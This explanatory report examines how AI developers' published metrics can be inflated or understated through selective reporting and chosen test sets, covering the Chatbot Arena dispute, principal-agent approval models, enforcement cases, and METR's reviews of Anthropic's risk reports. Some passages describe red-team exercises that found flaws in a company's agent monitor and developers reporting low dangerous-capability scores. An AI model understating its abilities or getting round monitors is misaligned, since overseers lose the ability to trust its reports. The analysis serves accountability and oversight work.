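Selective reporting means running several tests or versions and publishing only the favourable results. The published results can mislead even if each one is accurate. Suppose each test gives the model's true score plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. A single test is then right on average, but the best of N independent tests is too high on average, by an amount that increases with N and s.

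| Tests run, with only the best one published | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 s |
| 10 | 1.54 s |
| 27 | 2.0 s |
| 50 | 2.25 s |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tests. Going from 27 tests to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard deviation, so a limit on repeat tests has to be very low to do much good.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated selective publication on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means that the higher model should win about 64% of the time. Companies could test variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it launched Llama 4, and that Google had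 tested 10 between January and March 2025.

To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A company could have gained several places in the ranking by publishing only the higher score from either pair.

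Arena's *Our response* disputes the size of the effect, arguing that the identical copies had overlapping confidence ranges, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena is right about that. The ranges were about 21 points either side, and if they are 95% ranges, the standard deviation is a little under 11 points for each copy and about 15 for the difference between them, so a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. But a company that publishes only its best result exploits such chance differences, so the overlap doesn't answer the main complaint.

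The dispute is about the size of s, the standard deviation of the scores. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulated gains, with about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. With that standard deviation, choosing the best of 27 identical variants would add about 10 points. With the noisier scores from the experiment, it would add about 21, which on the usual scale raises an even chance of winning to about 53%. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a standard deviation of 65, far more than the voting noise in either case.

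Most of that larger gain must come from real differences between the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best variant, and that selection is a problem only when it picks a lucky score. This is reasonable as long as the company releases the variant that earned the score, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use.

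Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena was defending its own product, and replied that it had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. The arithmetic doesn't depend on either side's good faith, however, and both sides proposed useful remedies. Singh and colleagues wanted to stop companies withdrawing scores and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, suggesting a cap such as three. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark its score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

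Fresh data removes the luck from a score, because the chosen variant's earlier luck doesn't affect new votes. A score in a system card usually gets no such correction, because the developer tests only once, before launch. A regulator could correct for luck by retesting the chosen version on new tasks, but this wouldn't fix the problem of developers training a model to suit the test. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

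A developer that wants a low score can run several tests and publish only the lowest result, much as drug companies have left unfavourable trials unpublished. Suppose a rule restricts models that pass at least 45% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model's true pass rate is 50%. The score on a test of 50 independent tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so the model has a 24% chance of scoring below the limit. If the developer runs ten such tests with new tasks each time, the chance that at least one score is below the limit is about 94%, and the lowest score would be about 39% on average. An official who saw only that score could not tell that the model was over the limit.

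### When an unsafe product is worth submitting

A strict test can fail to keep bad products out if the reward for passing is large enough. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, set out the problem as a game between a regulator and an applicant, using drug approval as their main example. The applicant knows whether its product works and the regulator doesn't. The applicant pays C to run a trial and earns R if the regulator approves the product. If a worthless product has a probability a of passing, submitting it brings an expected profit of

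aR − C

This is positive whenever a exceeds C/R. To deter applicants who know their products are worthless, the regulator has to keep the false-approval rate at or below C/R.

In the paper's example, a trial costs $10 million and a worthless drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval brings $100 million, a company that submits a worthless drug loses $5 million on average. If approval brings $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average, so it has an incentive to apply even if it knows the drug does nothing. Suppose also that effective drugs pass 80% of the time and there are 20 worthless drugs for each effective one. On average, one worthless drug then passes for every 0.8 effective drugs, so about 56% of approved drugs are worthless.

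Bates and colleagues applied the rule to a simplified version of US drug regulation, assuming the trials cost $50 million. If approval requires two successful trials, a worthless drug has a 0.0625% chance of being approved. This deters a company when approval is worth $10 billion, but not when it is worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, a worthless drug has about a 4.9% chance, and a company for which approval is worth $10 billion would expect to gain $444 million by running the trials. Bates and colleagues treat this as an extreme case and note that the agency uses considerable discretion in practice.

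AI tests cost far less than clinical trials, while permission to release a leading model can be worth a great deal. For scale, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion in profit. Suppose a developer knows its safeguard is weak, a set of attacks costs $1 million to run, and approval is worth $500 million in profit. The ratio of cost to profit, C/R, is then 0.2%. If the regulator allowed a false-approval rate of 5%, the developer would expect to gain $24 million by applying.

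The regulator could respond by asking for more attacks. Suppose it approves a safeguard only if none of n independent attacks gets through. A weak safeguard that lets through 1 attack in 100 passes with probability 0.99^n. A good one that lets through 1 in 10,000 will also sometimes fail the test, and more often as n increases.

| Highest false-approval rate allowed | Attempts needed without a bypass | Chance that the good safeguard passes |
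|---|---|---|
| 5% | 299 | 97% |
| 0.2% | 619 | 94% |
| 0.004% | 1,008 | 90% |

Moving from 5% to 0.2% requires only about twice as many attempts. The bottom row is for a developer that can repeat the test privately for $20,000 in computing costs. If each run of the test cost $1 million, repetition wouldn't help a bluffer, because each run would break even at best. At $20,000 per run, a developer would need about 500 runs on average to pass the 0.2% standard, spending about $10 million to win $500 million. The relevant C is therefore the cost of one more run, which can be very small for AI tests.

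In this example, a strict standard places a fairly small burden on honest applicants. But real attacks resemble one another, so a thousand variations on one technique provide much less evidence than the table indicates. A regulator would need the attacks to be varied as well as numerous.

Bates and colleagues also considered letting the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. The regulator would cap the applicant's profit according to the trial result, choosing the caps so that a worthless product would earn no more than C on average. They proved that only arrangements with this property give the best worst-case outcome for a regulator who doesn't know how many applicants are bluffing. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent might be a staged release in which the regulator raises a limit on users or revenue as evidence accumulates.

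Some of the model's assumptions fit AI better than others. One is that the applicant knows the quality of its product, which Bates and colleagues concede is seldom true of drug companies. A developer may know about weaknesses it hasn't disclosed, but it can't know about attacks nobody has invented. The C/R rule deters bluffing but doesn't prevent honest mistakes, since a developer that wrongly believes its safeguard is strong will apply anyway.

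The model also assumes that the applicant can't secretly influence the result of the trial. This is probably its least realistic assumption for AI, because the developer often writes, runs and marks the test. If the developer can also choose an easy set of attacks, the actual false-approval rate may be many times the official one. The model leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which make bluffing less attractive. It assumes that applicants care only about average profit, but the rule still works for cautious applicants because they would be easier to deter. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the analysis to applicants with different attitudes to risk.

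Later papers deal with other gaps. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator sets the pass mark to reduce a combination of false approvals and false refusals, which is closer to what a licensing body has to do. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) allows the experiment to change as results arrive. AI tests often change in this way, because a team that finds a promising attack will usually try variations on it.

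### Penalties for false or unsupported figures

A penalty makes bluffing less profitable. If a regulator catches a share q of the false approvals and imposes a fine F each time, the expected profit from a bad application becomes a(R − qF) − C. In the $500 million example, a fine of $1 million that the regulator always collects would raise the highest safe false-approval rate from 0.2% to about 0.2004%. The expected fine, qF, has to be a large fraction of R to raise that rate substantially. American enforcement over AI performance figures has mostly involved small companies and penalties far below that level.

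The case closest to a safeguard metric concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. The company advertised rates of hallucination, meaning false statements that the software presents as fact, below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, and a hospital cannot tell from either label which errors count. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that the state alleged the metrics were probably inaccurate and deceptive.

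Pieces settled in September 2024 without a court deciding who was right. The agreement requires its advertising to clearly disclose how its metrics are defined. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces said the settlement was not financial. The company told HIPAA Journal that it denied any wrongdoing and believed its rate was accurate.

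An auditor would have found it laborious to check the claim of a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. If a reviewer examines n summaries and finds no severe errors, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, so supporting the claim would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which is enough, but someone with medical knowledge would have had to compare each of the 300,000 with the patient's record. A very low error rate is much easier to advertise than to prove, and developers of AI safeguards face the same problem when they claim to block nearly every attack.

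In a second case, Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found an accuracy of 53%. Guessing would have scored 50% if half of the test texts were written by people. The agency also alleged that Workado had used a model trained or adjusted only to classify academic writing. The 98% figure might well have been correct for academic papers, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) records that Workado claimed it for all types of AI text.

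In August 2025, the FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without "competent and reliable evidence". Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standard for such evidence is still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. This kind of order reverses the usual burden, because the company must have its evidence before it makes the claim. A licensing authority could apply the same principle to a published block rate by refusing to consider it unless the developer showed that the tested attacks resembled the ones it claimed to stop.

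Securities regulators have mostly pursued companies that claimed to use AI when they didn't. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had said its system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, although most orders needed human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud after he raised more than $42 million. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers abroad were completing purchases by hand.

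The Nate case is the most relevant to internal automation metrics because investors relied on a claim about how much work AI was doing without people. If the allegations are right, it was also a simple case to bring, because the claimed automation rate was high and the actual rate was zero. A dispute over whether AI leads 26% or 20% of a company's research would be much harder, because it would depend on how tasks are weighted and where the boundary between two levels of a scale is drawn.

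California's SB 53 applies more directly to the largest developers. Since January 2026, it has prohibited developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The ban would cover a made-up figure for how often a model blocks requests about biological weapons, but probably not an inflated coding score unless the score was relevant to catastrophic risk. The wording isn't limited to reassuring statements, so a developer that knowingly exaggerated a danger might also break the law.

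SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest researchers whose estimates turn out to be wrong, but it also helps a developer defend choosing the more favourable of two plausible methods. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. Several false statements could bring several penalties, but even a hundred maximum penalties would total $100 million, a fifth of the value of approval in the example above.

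The sums are much larger under securities law. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) takes its headline figure from Anthropic's October filing. Buyers of the shares can sue over a prospectus figure that was materially false or misleading when the share sale took effect, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares, so if a false metric caused a lasting 10% fall below the offer price, the claims could reach about $8 billion. The company could reduce that amount by showing that the price fell for other reasons, and a court might decide that the proportion of code written by Claude was not important to investors.

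This exposure gives Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to check a figure before it goes into a filing, so an official can reasonably trust it somewhat more than the same figure in a blog post. But its presence in a filing doesn't mean the government has verified it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

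### What the penalties do not reach

Most of these laws apply to false or misleading statements, but many practices that distort metrics produce literally accurate statements. A developer that tests 27 variants and publishes the best score has reported a real result. So has a developer that puts little effort into elicitation and reports a low score for hacking ability. An enforcer would have to argue that omitting this context made the number misleading.

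In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main securities rule against misleading statements to investors, but that a half-truth can. A company that publishes no results for a dangerous capability is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that publishes a flattering result and leaves out the others. It is unclear how a court would treat an accurate benchmark score that was the best of many. If publishing such a score could create liability, some developers would probably publish fewer figures, which would leave officials with less evidence.

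Consumer law protects buyers from deceptive marketing, and securities law protects investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Another federal law makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, which would cover false figures in a licence application. But prosecutors would have to prove that the applicant knew the statement was false, and a developer that never looked hard for a dangerous capability may not know that its model has it.

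Penalties also tend to come late. The FTC acted against Workado after the company had sold its product. That delay is tolerable for a text detector because customers can stop using it. But if a developer released a dangerous model for anyone to download, a fine imposed a year later would not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

A licensing rule could bring selective reporting under these laws by requiring applicants to list every version and every run of a named test. Leaving out a bad result would then make the list false, and the regulator could punish the omission without proving that the published score was misleading. The rule would need to define a run carefully, because developers test unfinished models constantly during training, and a list with thousands of routine checks would be little more useful than no list. The requirement might be workable if it covered only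 runs of the named test made after the developer has chosen its candidate versions for release, and if applicants also submitted computing logs that would let an inspector find missing runs.

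## Independent verification of developers' figures

People use "independent verification" to describe outside checks of AI developers that vary widely in depth. Some reviewers read only what the company has published, while others spend weeks inside the company. Most checks stop well short of reading the developer's computing logs, which an inspector has to do to find a missing test run. An official who hears that a figure has passed a check should therefore first ask which errors that check could have found.

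### Four depths of check

The shallowest check is to read the developer's published argument and ask whether the conclusion follows. A reader can find arithmetic mistakes, undefined terms, shifting baselines and conclusions that the data don't support. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, took this approach to Anthropic's figure of an eightfold increase in code output. Assuming that new code was as good and as concise as old code, he found that every standard economic model he used implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

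Estimates of research output based on the amount of code depend heavily on their assumptions. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power s, and other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2 if s is one third but about 1.5 if s is one fifth. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Nobody can settle the matter from the published number, because checking whether the new code is padded would require looking at the code. A reader also can't detect a false number that fits the rest of the argument, or a bad result that the company left out.

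The second level of verification is re-running the test through public access. This can reveal scores that outsiders can't reproduce and safeguards that fail on the product customers use. In the best-known case, OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

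Sampling error can't explain the gap between OpenAI's 25% score for o3 on FrontierMath and Epoch AI's lower one. Epoch AI used 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180, which would make the difference about four standard errors. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark in December, said the released version was not the one it had tested. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's, so there is no reason to think OpenAI invented the 25%. But a customer who relied on that figure would have expected a model more than twice as good at these problems as the one on sale. Epoch AI also had a connection to OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems.

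A public re-run can show that two scores differ, but not why. It also comes too late to inform a launch decision. It can't measure abilities blocked by a safeguard such as the one on Fable 5, and it can't test models that a company uses only internally.

Testers with privileged access, the third depth, can avoid some of these problems. A developer may give them an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards, or let them read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. They can then do their own elicitation and may find a dangerous ability that the developer missed. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes an assessment in which METR tested internal models at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic and could read their chains of thought.

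Testers with privileged access can also test a company's internal safeguards by attacking them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Even testers with this much access may not know whether the model they received is the one the company will ship, or whether a safeguard that works in the test is switched on everywhere else.

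The fourth depth is to inspect internal data and question staff. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors. Only this sort of check could reliably find such a fault, because anyone testing the public product would have found the classifiers working. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but an inspector with the logs could have found it earlier.

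Inspectors can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. But they depend on records the company has kept and agrees to show them, and those records may be inconclusive. METR found that much of the non-public evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

A deeper check doesn't necessarily include the shallower ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR never ran the unreleased models itself during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and had not asked to. It relied on interviews and the company's own records, so any mistake Anthropic made in scoring those models could have carried over into METR's estimate.

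### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's early reviews for Anthropic covered sabotage, the risk that a model might deliberately cause harm while working for the company or its customers. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, METR asked for further evidence, and both revised their documents. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with the unredacted text, and judged that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

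METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

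Anthropic counted one staff member's missing survey answer as a "no", although that person had never directly said that Opus 4.6 had a less than even chance of reaching the level the survey asked about. The error was small, but it made the result appear unanimous, and a unanimous "no" from a small group of experts is more persuasive than a "no" from everyone except one person who didn't answer.

METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the launch of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An official deciding in February whether to allow the launch would have had little of this evidence. The reviewer would have had to say then that the company had not shown the risk to be very low, and the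 decision would have depended on who bore the burden of proof.

METR published two versions of the review and recommended the original, which describes the risk report as METR received it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey result. Keeping both versions is good practice because a regulator who saw only the corrected report would not learn how often the company makes such errors. The risk report also relied on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

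Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review but hadn't. METR published its review on 5 November, as part of its wider work at the company. This was almost four months after the reporting period ended, long enough for the time horizon METR measures to double at the pace it found in 2026.

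METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public report had described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

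METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". That seems right, because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the indicator had about the same proportional error as METR's later benchmark estimate, and the true value was equally likely to be above or below 1.97, the chance that it exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not enough to justify an unqualified "not yet". The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty about whether the true value exceeded 2, which an official would most want to know about.

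A reviewer with only the public version could not have determined how close the estimate was to two. METR could do so because Anthropic shared the private version, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison.

### The eleven-week assessment

For its larger study, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. The study produced several figures for acceleration, which measure different things.

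| Acceleration | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | The estimate when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2 | The overall judgement of most of METR's team, who would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
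| About 12 | The average speed-up in their own work that staff reported in informal polls |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Brinsa, the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If a rule required only a 95% interval, a developer could therefore comply while leaving out the larger source of uncertainty.

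METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An official would need to know which explanation is right to judge whether Anthropic is really accelerating faster than the industry.

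The ranges are easy to confuse. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but those numbers come from METR's overall judgement, which drew on interviews and unpublished data as well as benchmarks. The METR team was not unanimous about that judgement.

Mowshowitz notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models, which outsiders could not have tested through public access, made a lasting change more plausible.

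METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how the increase is divided. That is below a threshold of two, but METR's uncertainty is easily wide enough to include a doubling. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as concluding from her colleagues' report that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Her reading is firmer than the "plausible" in METR's review, which suggests that even colleagues with the same evidence can disagree about whether a company has crossed a loosely worded threshold.

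None of this verifies Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research and development. Bot Mutiny's detailed summary of the assessment mentions no check of that index, and there is no sign that METR re-rated any of the 15,000 underlying tasks. Officials should treat the 26% as unverified. METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't verify it either, because it measures how fast the models improve, while the index measures who does the work. Even so, at least one forecast, quoted by Mowshowitz, already extends the index to predict that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027.

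### Vetoes, redactions and control of scope

A company can limit an outside check by blocking publication, removing evidence from the published version, or denying the checker access to some material. METR's agreements have reduced companies' power to block publication. Some of its earlier arrangements required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, though they could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

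At Anthropic, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but the company could redact any non-public information on its own authority. METR could disclose that the company had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It used that right to disclose how much of its best evidence was missing, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

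Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is serious. A public explanation of how Anthropic trains its models faster would help its competitors do the same, and many people want verification because they fear that AI is developing too fast. But this reason applies only to publication, so Anthropic could give the full evidence to a regulator bound by secrecy, or to a second evaluator who would say whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

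Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena the company, a blunter remedy that he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena might produce the documents, but legislators would need someone to interpret them. METR's staff had eleven weeks and could question the people who wrote the documents.

A developer's control over the scope of an assessment can be harder to notice than a redaction. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Anthropic had described computing power as one of the easier inputs to verify. There may have been a good practical reason for dropping the check, and METR disclosed the change, but an applicant for a licence shouldn't be able to cancel part of its own inspection. If METR's agreement had not let it mention the dropped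 check, outsiders would not have known about it.

### Audit levels and embedded assessors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 roughly matches the best current practice, a time-limited audit in which auditors take a good deal on trust. At the highest level, auditors would have continuous access and enough evidence to detect deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends Level 1 for all developers of the most advanced models and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading few.

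The levels would let a licensing rule require something more precise than "an independent audit". METR's work at Anthropic would probably sit towards the lower end despite its unusual access, because METR could not independently confirm that the records it saw were complete. A regulator might reasonably accept the first level as grounds for looking more closely at a model, but require a higher one before relying on a figure to exempt the model. However, nobody has yet shown how to carry out verification at the highest level at a large AI company.

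Embedded assessment is meant to get closer to that level by placing outsiders inside the company continuously. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company has no veto over what the six METR evaluators publish. However, it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

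A permanent team has the advantage of seeing how a figure changes between reports. It might notice that the company ran a test and never mentioned it, or stopped reporting a metric when it became embarrassing. A team that arrives after publication has to know what to ask for to find these omissions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

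METR has some good answers to the charge about its independence. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it model access and tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. METR disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Its conclusions are stronger evidence of independence. Since May it has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator controlled by the company would be unlikely to do. Gyges wrote before the second finding appeared.

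The objection about authority is much harder to answer. A bank supervisor has legal powers and stays even if the bank disliked its last report. METR has no such powers, and has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. METR needs no money from Anthropic, but an evaluator can do very little without access to the company. Amodei's comparison with banking would be fair if a regulator appointed the evaluators and only the regulator could remove them.

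Staffing may be less of an obstacle than it appears. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at five companies, the number METR lists as having taken part in its pilot risk assessments, would take roughly 550 person-weeks a year, or the work of about twelve people. But this would cover only how much AI is speeding up research. Assessments of biological weapons and hacking need different specialists, and people qualified to do such work can usually earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

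The time that verification takes is a further difficulty for pre-release decisions. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons grow by about 60% in eleven weeks, so a company would find it hard to wait for a full assessment of each model. If it launched first, the assessment would come too late to prevent harm. An embedded team could shorten the wait by doing much of the work before the model is finished.

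### Licensed private verifiers

Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would give private evaluators a legal status. The idea draws on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and each regulator would design its own tests and inspections. The government would then check the results and withdraw licences from regulators that performed poorly. Some US bills include versions of this model.

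Supporters argue that private bodies can pay market salaries and update their tests faster than a government agency. An IVO could also have a statutory right to internal data and a duty of confidentiality, so its access wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. That would answer much of what Gyges says about authority.

The main objection to independent verification organizations (IVOs) is that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors. Suppose three IVOs each have an independent 10% chance of passing an unsafe model. A developer that applies to only one has a 10% chance of approval, but one that can try the next after each refusal has about a 27% chance. IVOs that want repeat business also have a reason to be lenient. The government could assign an IVO at random, or at least require developers to disclose every refusal.

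There is good experimental evidence that such changes work, though it comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

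An AI regulator could copy most of this arrangement, including a central fund paid for by a levy on developers, but the repeat measurements would be hard to reproduce. A second team can re-run a benchmark or re-rate a sample of tasks, but it can't directly measure how far AI has sped up a company's research, the way a probe in a chimney measures emissions. For figures of that kind, a second opinion from another IVO would show how much experts disagree, but not which of them was right.

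### Proof that a stated test was run

For simpler figures, cryptography could partly replace trust in the inspector. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters the weights. The tester does the same for the tasks and the scoring code. Both then load their encrypted files into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The processor computes hashes of what it has loaded, runs the test, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to confirm that a particular score came from particular weights, tasks and code.

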